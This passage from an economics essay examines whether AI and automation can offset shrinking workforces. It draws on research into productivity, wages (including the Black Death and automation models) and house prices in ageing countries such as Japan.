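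If AI were already greatly speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster than before. One result hints that they are. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's combined index of capabilities, above both the previous record of 169 and the earlier trend. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, caution that this is a single data point.

Experiments in laboratory science still take time. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They use language models mainly to review literature, write and code. Biologists have had AlphaFold since 2021, but it has not yet led to more new drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 55 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025. A drug usually takes about ten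 years to develop, so it is too early to expect much.

### Computing power as a research workforce

In Jones's second model, with a β of 3, if the population shrinks by 1% a year, each remaining person's research effort must rise by 4% a year to keep growth at 1% a year. Computing power is growing many times faster than that.

| What is growing | Multiplied each year by |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 |
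| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3 |
| Capacity to run AI agents, over one year | 4.6 |
| AI performance per dollar, over three years | 13 |

All four estimates come from Epoch AI. The first three are from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* and Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. In the fourth, Stewart reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% every quarter.

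Much of the growth in computing power comes from spending, which cannot keep rising at this pace. Anthropic's spending on computing has quadrupled each year and is now close to $40 billion a year, according to You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If it kept quadrupling, it would exceed US GDP within five years.

Falling costs could last longer. In the earlier illustration, research effort keeps growing if cheaper computing adds more to it each year than the loss of people takes away (aq > η). Even if AI performance per dollar improved by only about 25% a year, a tenth of its recent pace, computers would have to do just over 4% of research tasks to offset a population decline of 1% a year. AI probably does more than that already. But the condition assumes that computers can substitute for people without limit, and the evidence on open-ended research gives reason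 to doubt this.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), Li and Bye estimate that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run enough AI agents to work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. If 5% of those hours went to research, they would equal the hours of 7 to 35 million full-time researchers. UNESCO counted about 9 million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018.

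An hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running large numbers of agents in parallel makes AI dramatically more capable. Research also competes with other uses of the same chips, and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI's output appears to be growing much faster than supply.

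### Acemoglu's forecast for production

Acemoglu's 2024 forecast for AI, a gain in TFP of less than 0.53% over ten years, comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. The method was to multiply the share of tasks that AI would take on by the saving on each:

gain in TFP = share of tasks × reduction in their cost

Acemoglu combined an earlier estimate that AI could help with tasks worth about 20% of output with another that using it would be profitable for 23% of those tasks within ten years. The profitable tasks make up about 4.6% of output. Early experiments suggested that AI reduced the labour cost of a task by about 27%, or its total cost by about 14.4%, which implies a saving of 0.66% of output. Acemoglu lowered this figure to 0.53% because the experiments had tested tasks that were easy to learn.

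The formula is still useful, but the numbers are based on the AI of 2023. If firms used AI for the full 20% of tasks, the gain would be 2.9%. If AI also halved the cost of those tasks, the gain would be 10%, enough over ten years to offset a workforce that shrinks by 1% a year.

### What happens when workers use AI

Studies of individual workplaces found a wide range of effects. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained the most.

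However, a 2025 experiment by the evaluation group METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer models, many programmers did not want to do tasks without AI. This suggests that the tools had improved a lot, but it also made the gain hard to measure, because programmers kept the tasks on which AI helped most out of the experiment.

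Saving time on a task does not always raise output. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. Chatbot users said they saved about 3% of their working time, but the records showed no change in their hours.

National surveys suggest that by late 2025 AI had already added more to output than Acemoglu expected in a decade, if workers used the time they saved to produce more. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated in late 2025 that AI was saving 1.6% of all working hours in the United States, enough to raise output per hour by up to 1.3%. The Bank of Korea put the potential gain in South Korea at about 1% that year.

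For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% said it had not affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is almost 0.5% a year, about half of what a country would need to offset a workforce shrinking by 1% a year.

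Revenue is another measure of AI's importance. Stewart puts Anthropic's yearly revenue at $65 billion and OpenAI's at $40 billion, together about 0.1% of world output. Customers presumably gain more than they pay, but with revenue this small, AI is unlikely to be doing several per cent of the world's work. That could change quickly, since Li and Bye report that the leading developers' revenues have been growing fivefold each year.

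### Care, building and farming

Ageing countries are short of people for work that AI on a computer cannot do. Japan's health ministry estimates that the country will need 2.72 million care workers in 2040, about 570,000 more than it had in 2022.

Japan has supported the development of care robots for many years, with modest results. In a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 Japanese care institutions, only about 10% had introduced any. The anthropologist James Wright (*Robots Won't Save Japan*, 2023) watched a nursing home try out a lifting machine, a robotic seal and a humanoid that led exercises. Staff had to move the robots, set them up and watch over them, so the robots created work as well as saving it.

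*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025) is more encouraging. Japanese homes that adopted robots kept their staff more easily and restrained residents less often, but they also employed more people. Robots may therefore help with the staff shortage by making care work less exhausting, but each resident may still need about as much human attention.

Machines do better on predictable sites. At the Naruse Dam in northern Japan, the builder Kajima has run as many as 14 driverless bulldozers, rollers and dump trucks with three or four people supervising them. Few building jobs are so repetitive, and the machines that compact a dam cannot do other work such as rewiring an old house. Japan had 4.8 million construction workers in 2024, down from 6.9 million in 1997, and more than a third of them were 55 or older.

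Farming is losing workers even faster. The number of people in Japan whose main work is on their own farm fell from 1.36 million in 2020 to 1.02 million in 2025, or almost 6% a year. A whole population would shrink more slowly than that even at South Korea's birth rate. The average age of these farmers is about 67. Self-steering tractors and spraying drones let the remaining farmers manage more land, especially on flat rice fields, but are less useful on steep plots and in orchards.

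Most robots work in factories. China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, and South Korea has about one for every ten manufacturing workers, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Factory robots can ease labor shortages elsewhere if factory workers move into care or construction, but a welder would need retraining to become a nurse and may not want to.

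In a 2025 simulation, the Bank of Korea estimated that an ageing and shrinking workforce would reduce South Korea's total output by 16.5% by 2050, but by only 5.9% if firms adopted AI widely. AI would thus make up for almost two-thirds of the loss. This is a forecast of what AI could do, based on assumptions about which jobs it will help with.

### Looking for AI in national statistics

If AI were already offsetting a shrinking workforce, output per hour would be growing faster than it used to, by about as much as total hours were falling. The improvement would be largest in the industries that use AI most. Countries with few young workers would also have fewer unfilled jobs without producing less.

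Output per hour in the United States grew by more than 2% in both 2024 and 2025, compared with about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. AI may have contributed, but the improvement began before many firms used it. Even in mid-2025, the US Census Bureau found that only about 9% of firms used AI to produce goods or services, though its question was narrower than the one in the survey of executives. The American workforce was also still growing, so machines were not making up for a loss of workers.

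Europe is a better test because its population is older. Between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2024, output per hour rose by 0.9% in the euro area and by 6.7% in the United States, according to the European Central Bank. Firms in both places could buy the same AI, so most of the difference must have other causes.

In Japan, the number of people aged 15 to 64 has been falling since the 1990s. The country has so far made up for the missing workers mostly by employing more women and older people, rather than by using machines, and employment reached a record in 2024 as a result. Employers still reported some of the worst labour shortages in more than thirty years.

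These figures rule out the idea that AI had already transformed production by 2025, but they are consistent with a small effect. Acemoglu's 0.66% over ten years is less than 0.07% a year, and even a gain of 1% over three years would be hard to distinguish from the economy's normal ups and downs. The more capable models of 2026 came too late to affect these figures.

### How quickly the rest could follow

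Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They think this could change, and want researchers to ask how trials could become faster. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar case in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

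*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that the comparison underestimates how different superintelligent AI would be. Recent events give more concrete reasons to doubt it. A factory owner in 1900 had to rebuild the factory to make full use of electric motors, while an office worker can start using a better model the day it comes out. Stewart reports that the share of people who use AI almost every day has more than doubled. The boundary between checkable and open-ended work also moves. In mid-2025, AI matched the best high-school students at mathematics, and by the end of 2026 it had solved problems that professionals had worked on for generations. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over more tasks once AI can do them to the required standard, as they have with charts.

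This argument is convincing for work that people do on computers. In Quanta Magazine (2026), the mathematician Noga Alon says that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done", and mathematicians did not need a regulator's approval to use them. The argument is weaker for hospitals, building sites and farms, where someone has to approve, buy and maintain machines that mostly do not exist yet.

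Populations shrink gradually, though, so even slow adoption of AI could be enough to keep total output from falling. If AI took forty years to double what each worker produces, it would add about 1.7% a year to output per worker, more than enough to offset a workforce shrinking by 1% a year. At South Korea's birth rate, the doubling would have to happen within about twenty years. In either case, output per worker would have to keep rising afterward, because the population would still be shrinking.

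## What happens to wages

Wages don't necessarily rise when a country maintains its output with fewer workers. They depend mainly on how much one more worker would add to output, which economists call the marginal product of labour.

### Why scarce workers can earn more

Suppose that one worker on a farm can harvest 10 tonnes of grain a year, two can harvest 18, three 24 and four 28. The fourth worker adds 4 tonnes. If many such farms compete for workers, each worker's wage will be about 4 tonnes, because a landowner who paid more would lose money on the fourth worker and one who paid less would lose workers to a neighbour. The four workers together earn 16 tonnes and the landowner keeps the other 12.

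If one worker retires and nobody takes the job, the last worker hired now adds 6 tonnes, so the wage rises from 4 tonnes to 6. The three remaining workers earn 18 tonnes and the landowner keeps 6. Output per worker has risen by only 14%, from 7 tonnes to 8, but wages have risen by 50%, because workers have also gained at the landowner's expense.

In Solow's model, the owners of capital always receive the same share of income, so wages and output per worker rise by the same percentage. If that share is one-third, losing 10% of the workers while keeping all the machines raises wages by 3.6%.

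### How the gain fades

That gain lasts only as long as each worker has more capital than before. If the workforce falls once and then stays constant, the country saves too little to replace all its machines as they wear out. With the saving and depreciation rates used earlier for Solow's model, half of the gain is gone after 16 years. If the workforce keeps shrinking, capital per worker stays permanently higher. When population growth drops from +1% to −1% a year, wages then rise by the same 17% as output per person.

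Investors can end the wage gain much sooner by investing abroad. Suppose they can earn 5% a year in other countries. When workers become scarce at home, each machine has fewer people to run it and earns less than 5%. Investors then build their next factories abroad until the return at home is back to 5%. By then, capital per worker and the wage are back where they started. In the simulation by Benzell and colleagues, where capital can move between countries, the lower birth projections barely raised China's average wage. Capital can't move away from a worldwide shortage of workers, so that should raise wages more than a shortage in one country.

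### The Black Death

The largest test of this theory began in October 1347, when ships brought the plague to Sicily. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, estimate that about 40% of western Europeans died within five years. Mortality was about 55% in England and 50% in Italy, but only 20% to 35% in the Low Countries, central Europe and Portugal. The plague left land, buildings and tools intact, and a town's death rate had little to do with its size or trade. Later differences in wages are therefore fairly good evidence of the effect of population loss.

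At first, crops rotted in the fields, and English prices rose by 27% in two years while the law held down pay. Real wages (wages adjusted for prices) fell by about 20%. In Florence, where the authorities let urban wages rise, the real wages of unskilled building workers rose by 87%.

English wages then rose for about a century. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, compared the 1340s with the 1360s and found that each 1% fall in population raised real wages by about 0.7%. England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, which at that rate would raise wages by 62%. As the population recovered, wages fell again, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels. The gain lasted so long because the plague kept returning and the population grew back slowly. They estimate that the population took more than a century to regain even half of what it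 lost in an outbreak.

### Why wages rose slowly and not everywhere

English employers tried to stop wages from rising by law. From 1349, Parliament and the king capped wages and restricted workers' freedom to move. Jedwab and colleagues think the caps worked well in the 1350s, but employers short of workers had good reason to break them. Bailey (2025), in *The implementation of national labour legislation in England after the Black Death*, notes that the laws soon failed despite several revisions. In eastern Europe, lords later imposed or strengthened serfdom, which tied peasants to the land. Labour scarcity did little for these peasants because they could not leave for a better offer.

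Losing people also did economic damage. Spain already had few people for its land, and when it lost more, trade and specialised work declined. Real wages and output per person fell for the rest of the century. In Egypt, farming depended on irrigation canals that took the same work to maintain however many people they fed. With too few people to do that work, canals decayed, fields flooded, and real wages in Cairo fell. These are medieval examples of the fixed costs that worry Geruso and Spears.

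Even in England, many workers gained little. *The Commercialization of Labour Markets* (Claridge, Delabastita and Gibbs, 2025) uses pay records from the farms of English lords around 1300 and 1400. Harvest workers' cash pay quadrupled to 12 pence a week, but they no longer received grain as well. Ploughmen, carters and shepherds, who worked all year and took much of their pay in grain, gained only modestly, and dairymaids earned slightly less than before. The estimate by Bouscasse and colleagues uses the daily wages of building workers, so it may overstate the gain for a typical worker. People also worked fewer days, so yearly earnings rose less than daily wages. Holidays that did not fall on a Sunday increased from 20–27 a year to about 40.

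Inequality fell, as in the farm example. Jedwab and colleagues report that in the parts of Europe with records, the richest tenth owned 65% to 70% of all wealth in the early fourteenth century and about 50% by 1450.

### What has changed since the fourteenth century

Land now affects wages much less than it did in medieval times. If the world's population halved, having more natural resources per person would raise wages by only about 2%. The effect is larger in poor countries, where resources account for about 30% of income. Jedwab and colleagues cite an estimate that halving the population there would make people 26% richer. A rich country could gain as much at first if it kept all its capital, but the gain could shrink as people built fewer machines. Medieval landowners could not reduce the amount of land in the same way.

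New ideas affect wages much more than labor scarcity does. Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth in England before 1600, so a shrinking medieval population had little progress to lose. Today, technical progress of 1.5% a year raises wages by 26% in about 15 years. If a shrinking population slowed this progress, workers could eventually lose more in wages than they gain from being scarce.

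The plague also killed people of all ages within a few years, whereas low birth rates shrink the workforce slowly because fewer young people enter it. This gives investors time to adjust and leaves firms with many older employees.

### When older workers stay on

In the United States, the pay gap between older and younger workers has widened, although we would expect a scarcity of young workers to narrow it. The share of full-time private jobs held by people aged 20 to 24 fell by 7 percentage points between 1976 and 2024. *The Age Divide in the American Workplace* (Bianchi and Paradisi, 2026) reports that workers over 50 earned about 35% more than workers under 30 in the late 1970s and 47% more in 2024.

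Older workers' advantage in holding the best jobs has also grown. In the mid-1970s, workers over 50 were 5 percentage points more likely than workers under 30 to be managers with pay in the top quarter. By 2024 the gap was 8.3 points, even though these jobs had grown from about 5% to 7% of all jobs.

Bianchi and Paradisi blame blocked promotions. When managers retire later, the people below them wait longer to be promoted, unless the firm is growing fast enough to create new posts. After an unexpected pension reform in Italy kept older workers in their jobs, their younger colleagues got fewer promotions and smaller raises, but only in firms with little room to expand. When the Netherlands raised its pension age, other employees lost almost as many hours of work as older workers gained.

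These reforms are better evidence than the long American trend, which has other causes too. Young Americans' wages fell most between 1976 and 1995, when the large baby-boom generation was still filling junior jobs. Work now also depends more on judgement, which favours experienced workers. Jobs that require a lot of decision-making grew from 6% of employment in 1960 to more than a third in 2018.

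In a simple calculation, later retirement delays promotion more than a slow population decline does. Suppose that everyone works from 25 to 65 and the oldest fifth of workers hold the senior jobs. People then reach a senior job at about 56 if the population grows by 1% a year, at 57 if it is constant and at 58 if it shrinks by 1% a year. At South Korea's birth rate, they reach one at 60. If the population is constant but everyone works until 70, they reach one at 61.

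Slow growth makes both problems worse, because firms that are not expanding create few new positions. *Countries for Old Men* (Bianchi and Paradisi, 2024), an earlier study of several countries, found that the pay gap between young and old widened more in firms that were older, larger and slower-growing. The delay can also harm firms later if their next managers have had less practice. Bianchi and Paradisi recommend that older employees train younger ones, but American employers have been paying for less training since the early 2000s.

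### When machines raise wages and when they lower them

A shortage of workers gives firms a reason to automate, and automation affects wages in two opposite ways. Suppose a warehouse buys robots to carry boxes. The people who carried the boxes must look for other work and compete with those already doing it, which lowers wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. But the robots also make deliveries cheaper, so customers order more and the warehouse needs more people for the tasks that robots cannot do, which raises wages through what they call the productivity effect.

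Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out which effect is stronger. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task people can. In their model, the productivity effect is stronger at first, because machines are plentiful and workers are scarce. As machines take over more tasks, displaced workers crowd into fewer and fewer others, and wages eventually fall.

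Their formulas can also show what happens when there are fewer workers. Imagine an economy with 400 machines and either 100 or 80 workers. A machine is exactly as good as a worker at any task it can do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The table gives wages as a multiple of what they would be without automation.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage with 100 workers | Wage with 80 workers | Gain from having fewer workers | Labour's share of income with 100 workers |
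|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.68 | 1.70 | 1% | 97% |
| 50% | 2.56 | 2.78 | 9% | 80% |
| 60% | 2.56 | 2.97 | 16% | 64% |
| 70% | 1.99 | 2.55 | 28% | 42% |
| 80% | 1.00 | 1.42 | 42% | 20% |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 20% |

With 100 workers, wages peak when machines can do about 55% of tasks. At 80%, people are no longer scarcer than machines, so an extra worker adds only as much output as an extra machine, and wages stop depending on the number of workers. With 80 workers, this happens at 83%. Having fewer workers therefore raises wages most just before people stop being scarcer than machines, and not at all after that.

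The table assumes a fixed number of machines, but automation makes machines more profitable, so people build more of them. More machines make the remaining human work more valuable. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation and investment, in which wages can fall even if machines can never do every task.

In Korinek and Suh's model, if capital can grow by at most 4% a year, wages grow fastest when machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. If machines take over more than 4% of those tasks each year, wages eventually fall until a worker earns no more than a machine.

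They simulated four scenarios, with values that let capital grow much faster than it does today:

- Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Wages and output both grow by about 2% a year.
- Machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise a little and then collapse before the 20 years are over.
- Machines can do everything after five years. Wages collapse after about three.
- Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some remain hard to automate. Wages collapse, then start growing again after about nine years, when investment has caught up.

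Scarce land or minerals would make things worse for workers, because people cannot produce more of them to go with the new machines. When Korinek and Suh gave such resources 10% of income, wages peaked after about ten years even in the first scenario. In another version, society reserves some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. If there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep rising even when machines could do everything. In a third version, workers differ in skill, and a shrinking group of highly skilled workers earns more and more while most people's work loses its value.

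### When machines can do nearly everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) finds that in a world with AGI, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If a firm can replace a translator with computing that costs $15,000 a year, it has no reason to pay the translator more than that.

This need not make workers poorer than they are today. Replacing a person would be expensive if the computing power needed could earn a lot elsewhere, so wages could be high. In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than before AGI. Wages do worse in Korinek and Suh's scenarios, but in both models they depend on what machines can produce and not on the number of workers, so having fewer people would no longer give any of them more bargaining power.

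Some jobs might survive because replacing the people in them is not worth the computing power. Computing would go first to the work that limits growth. Restrepo thinks growth may not depend on many of today's jobs, so people could keep them (Fortune, 2026).

Labour's share of income falls towards zero in Restrepo's model, because output grows with computing power while each person's work adds a limited amount. Suppose workers receive 60% of income, and total wages then stay constant while output grows by 18% a year, as it eventually does in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario. Labour's share would fall to 1% in about 25 years. Most people would then need income from capital or from the government, which could no longer raise much from taxes on wages.

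### What AI has done to pay so far

Studies of actual pay show nothing like this yet. Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in Danish workers' hours or earnings, and their data rule out an average effect on earnings larger than about 2%. In the 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years. A workforce shrinking by 1% a year loses more than that in a single year.

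AI may already be reducing job opportunities for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed occupations, while pay had changed little. Other causes, such as higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies, may explain part of the fall. If AI takes over the tasks that beginners learn from, young people could find it hard to start a career even in a country short of young workers. Bianchi and Paradisi consider the effect of AI on careers uncertain, because AI could also help firms grow and create more senior posts.

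These studies mostly cover AI from 2023 to 2025. They show that early chatbots had little effect on average wages, which is weak evidence about how the agents of late 2026 affect wages.

### Will wages rise or fall?

Wages depend mainly on whether capital per worker keeps up with automation. In the economy in the table, wages fall from 2.56 to 1 as the share of tasks that machines can do rises from 60% to 80%. Keeping wages at 2.56 would require 88% more capital per worker. Investment and a shrinking workforce both raise capital per worker. If the capital stock grows by 2% a year, an 88% increase takes 32 years with a constant workforce, 21 years if the workforce shrinks by 1% a year and 12 years if it shrinks by 3.4%.

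Wages end up higher if machines take over those tasks more slowly than that, and lower if they do it faster. A shrinking workforce can therefore protect wages against automation that takes decades, but it cannot do much if most of the change comes within five years. It also does not help once machines can do nearly everything.

A single country can also keep up by attracting capital from abroad. If investors supply as many machines as it can use at a constant return, Korinek and Suh's formulas imply that automation raises wages until machines can do every task. Under the same condition, the number of workers does not affect wages. For a country like Japan or South Korea, foreign investment and the worldwide pace of AI may therefore matter more for pay than its own birth rate.

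None of these calculations includes the effect of population on new ideas. A smaller population would have fewer researchers, and if AI does not make up for the missing ones, wages could be lower despite the shortage of workers.

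## What happens to house prices

Housing is most households' largest expense, and a home is usually its owner's largest asset. A smaller population needs fewer homes, so we would expect prices to fall. How far they fall also depends on interest rates, incomes, how many people share each home and where they want to live.

### Price as the value of future rents

A home is worth what people would pay to live in it, now and in the future. If rents grow at a constant rate, the price is

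P = R ÷ (r + c − g)

Here R is the yearly rent, r is the real interest rate, c is the yearly cost of upkeep and tax as a share of the price, and g is the expected growth of rents after inflation.

Suppose a home costs 2,000, rents for 100 a year, and rises in value by 1% a year. If r is 4% and c is 2%, the owner gives up 80 a year in interest and pays 40 for upkeep and tax, but gains 20 from the rise in value. Owning therefore costs 100 a year, the same as renting. People would rather rent if the price were higher and buy if it were lower.

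If people instead expect rents to fall by 1% a year, the price drops to about 1,430, even though this year's rent is still 100. But the interest rate may fall too, because a shrinking population needs less new capital. If the rate falls to 3%, the price is about 1,670.

| Expected growth of rents per year | Price if the interest rate is 4% | Price if it is 3% | Price if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
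| +1% | 2,000 | 2,500 | 3,330 |
| 0 | 1,670 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| −1% | 1,430 | 1,670 | 2,000 |
| −3.4% | 1,060 | 1,190 | 1,350 |

If the interest rate falls by as much as rent growth does, house prices do not change. In Solow's model, when population growth drops from +1% to −1%, the return on capital falls by 2.8 percentage points and growth in total output falls by only 2, so house prices could rise. A single country cannot count on such a fall in interest rates, because they depend largely on the world market.

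A distant decline in rents hardly affects today's house prices. At an interest rate of 4%, if rents stay constant for 30 years and then fall by 1% a year, a home is worth only about 2% less today than if rents stayed constant forever. By the time the decline starts, the home is worth 14% less than it would be with constant rents.

### Why prices fall more easily than they rise

Builders can add homes within a year or two, but a home lasts for decades. Suppose a town has 1,000 homes and building another costs $200,000. If ten more families arrive, builders put up ten more homes and the price stays near $200,000. If ten families leave, their homes remain, and owners compete for the families who are left. The price can then fall far below $200,000, because nobody needs new homes and the price no longer has to cover the cost of building them.

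Glaeser and Gyourko (2005), in *Urban Decline and Durable Housing*, tested this idea on 321 American cities between 1970 and 2000. In growing cities, 1% more population growth over a decade was associated with a 0.23% rise in real house prices. In shrinking cities, a 1% larger population loss was associated with a 1.8% fall. In the cities with data on building costs, 42% of single-family homes in 1980 were worth less than they would have cost to build.

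Losing people may not have caused all of the fall in prices, because cities such as Detroit also lost well-paid jobs, which would have lowered prices anyway. But cheap homes persuaded some people to stay in Detroit or move there. They cannot do the same for a whole country that shrinks because of low birth rates, unless they attract immigrants, so prices might have to fall further before people used the spare homes.

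House prices also depend on how fast the number of households falls. If 1% of homes wear out each year and the number of households falls by 0.5% a year, builders still have to replace half of the lost homes, and prices must stay high enough to cover the cost of building them. If the number of households falls by 2% a year, the number of empty homes grows even if nobody builds anything.

Glaeser and Gyourko found a few exceptions, mostly in coastal California, where prices rose much faster than population. They blame planning rules that limit building. Where such rules apply, a home may sell for $1 million although the building would cost only $300,000 to replace. The other $700,000 is the price of land on which people are allowed to build. If demand fell, this part of the price would shrink first. Looser planning rules would also reduce it, even without a fall in population.

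Land matters in most other places too. *Too Many Houses, Too Few People* (Deng, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) cites research that attributes virtually all of the long-run rise in house prices since 1870 to land. People can produce more buildings but not more land in the middle of Tokyo. Land also accounts for most of the loss when prices fall. If land makes up 70% of a home's price and the building keeps its value, a 20% fall in the price reduces the land's value by 29%. In a village where land is only 10% of the price, the same fall wipes out the land's value and leaves the home worth less than it would cost to build.

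### The American crash that did not come

*The Baby Boom, the Baby Bust, and the Housing Market* (Mankiw and Weil, 1989) is the best-known forecast of falling house prices. Mankiw and Weil used the 1970 census to estimate housing demand at each age. They found that children add little to demand, and that a person's demand rises sharply between the ages of 20 and 30. The large generation born after the Second World War had therefore raised demand in the 1970s, and the smaller generation that followed would slow the growth of demand in the 1990s.

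Mankiw and Weil then compared demand with real house prices since 1947. Their simplest equation amounts to

growth of prices = 4.65 × growth of demand − 6.5%

They expected demand to grow by 0.68% a year in the 1990s, which implied that prices would fall by about 3.3% a year. They predicted a total fall of 47% over the twenty years to 2007. But real house prices rose by an average of 3.5% a year from 1987 to 2004, or about 80% in total, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Housing Markets and Demographics*.

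The forecast went wrong mainly because its equation included a time trend, estimated from forty years of data, that lowered prices by 6.5% a year. Demand had to grow by 1.4% a year just to keep prices constant, and if it stopped growing, prices would halve about every eleven years. There is no good economic reason for that. Demand was still going to grow, only more slowly, and builders can respond by building less. Engelhardt and Poterba found in 1991 that the same relationship did not fit Canada. Lower interest rates, higher incomes and immigration also supported American prices.

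Mankiw and Weil warned about extrapolating beyond their data, but added that even half the predicted fall in prices would be a major economic event. They also found that buyers in the 1970s had apparently not anticipated a rise in demand that was predictable from birth records. If buyers are equally slow to notice a shrinking population, prices will fall when the population declines instead of long before.

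### Later estimates from many countries

Later studies compared several countries, because a single country has only one episode of ageing. *Ageing and asset prices* (Takáts, 2010) used data from 22 rich countries between 1970 and 2009. Real house prices were about 1% higher for each 1% rise in either population or output per person. They were about two-thirds of 1% lower for each 1% rise in the old-age ratio, the number of old people relative to people of working age.

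If the age mix is constant, house prices move roughly in line with total output. Suppose that the population falls by 1% a year and output per person grows by 1.5%. With a stable age mix, real house prices rise by about 0.5% a year. If the old-age ratio is also rising, for example from 30% to 47% over 30 years, they fall by about 0.5% a year. On these estimates, the ageing that comes first lowers annual price growth by about one percentage point, as much as the population decline that follows.

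Takáts calculated that population change would make American house prices about 30% lower by 2050 than otherwise, with larger effects in most of continental Europe and in Japan. In the journal version, *Aging and house prices* (2012), the effect averages about 0.8 percentage points a year across rich countries. These figures estimate the effect of population change alone, so prices could still rise. Italian prices have risen strongly since 1970, even though population change pulled them down by about 1.3 points a year.

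The newest estimates are similar. In the 16 countries that Deng and colleagues studied, one more old person per 100 people of working age was associated with real house prices about 2.5% lower. Takáts's estimate implies 2.7% for a country that has 25 old people per 100 of working age. The two studies use many of the same countries and years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

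Deng and colleagues argue that governments overestimate future births, so builders put up too many homes. Eastern Germany is their clearest example. After reunification, builders added more than two million homes there for people who never came. By the early 2000s, over a fifth of homes in cities such as Leipzig were empty, and the government later paid for the demolition of nearly 350,000 homes.

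Their statistical test of this argument is weaker. Ageing that forecasters missed appeared to lower prices 76% more than ageing they predicted. But the estimate for missed ageing is imprecise, and both effects disappear when the data start in 1989 instead of 1986.

They also found that lower interest rates raise house prices less in countries with older populations. A cut of one percentage point raised prices by about 2% in Ireland and New Zealand, but had almost no clear effect in Germany or Italy. The formula implies a rise of about 20% if people expect the cut to last forever. Most cuts do not last, but the weaker effect in countries with older populations is still a reason not to rely on falling interest rates to protect prices there.

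Rents can move differently from prices. Hiller and Lerbs found in *Aging and Urban House Prices* that in German cities that aged faster, prices grew more slowly but rents grew more quickly. That could happen if buyers expect rents to fall later, or if old people sell their homes and rent instead.

### Japan's nine million empty homes

Japan's population has been shrinking since about 2010. In October 2023, 9.0 million of the country's 65.0 million homes were vacant, according to the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *News Bulletin* (2024). That share, 13.8%, was the highest on record. *Number of Vacant Homes in Japan Reaches Record 9 Million* reports that the number of vacant homes had doubled in thirty years.

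Most of these homes are not abandoned, although news reports often describe them all that way. The Sun's *Vacant homes in Japan hit record 9 mln* reports that 4.43 million were waiting for a tenant, 330,000 were for sale and 380,000 were second homes. The other 3.85 million, about 6% of all homes, were not on the market or in use as second homes. This group has grown by 80% since 2003, according to Global Construction Review's *Japan now has 9 million vacant homes*.

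Japan also kept building homes. Between 2018 and 2023, the total number of homes rose by 2.6 million and the number of empty ones by about 0.5 million. About 2.1 million more homes were therefore in use, even though the population fell, because households were getting smaller. For example, 80 people in households of 2 need 40 homes, the same number as 100 people in households of 2.5.

Shrinking households can only postpone the fall in demand for housing, since no household has fewer than one person. According to Japan's Statistics Bureau, about one in seven Japanese households is already a person aged 65 or over living alone. When that person dies or moves to a nursing home, their home is left empty.

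### What drove Japanese prices after 1990

Real house prices in Japan rose by more than 9% a year for four decades after the war. They began their long fall in 1991, almost twenty years before the population began to shrink, so population decline does not explain the timing well.

The formula shows how this could happen without anyone leaving. With an interest rate of 4% and costs of 2%, a home that rents for 100 is worth 5,000 if buyers expect rents to grow by 4% a year. Once they expect only 1%, it is worth 2,000, a fall of 60%. Japanese banks had lent heavily against land at boom prices, and the bad loans held back lending for years.

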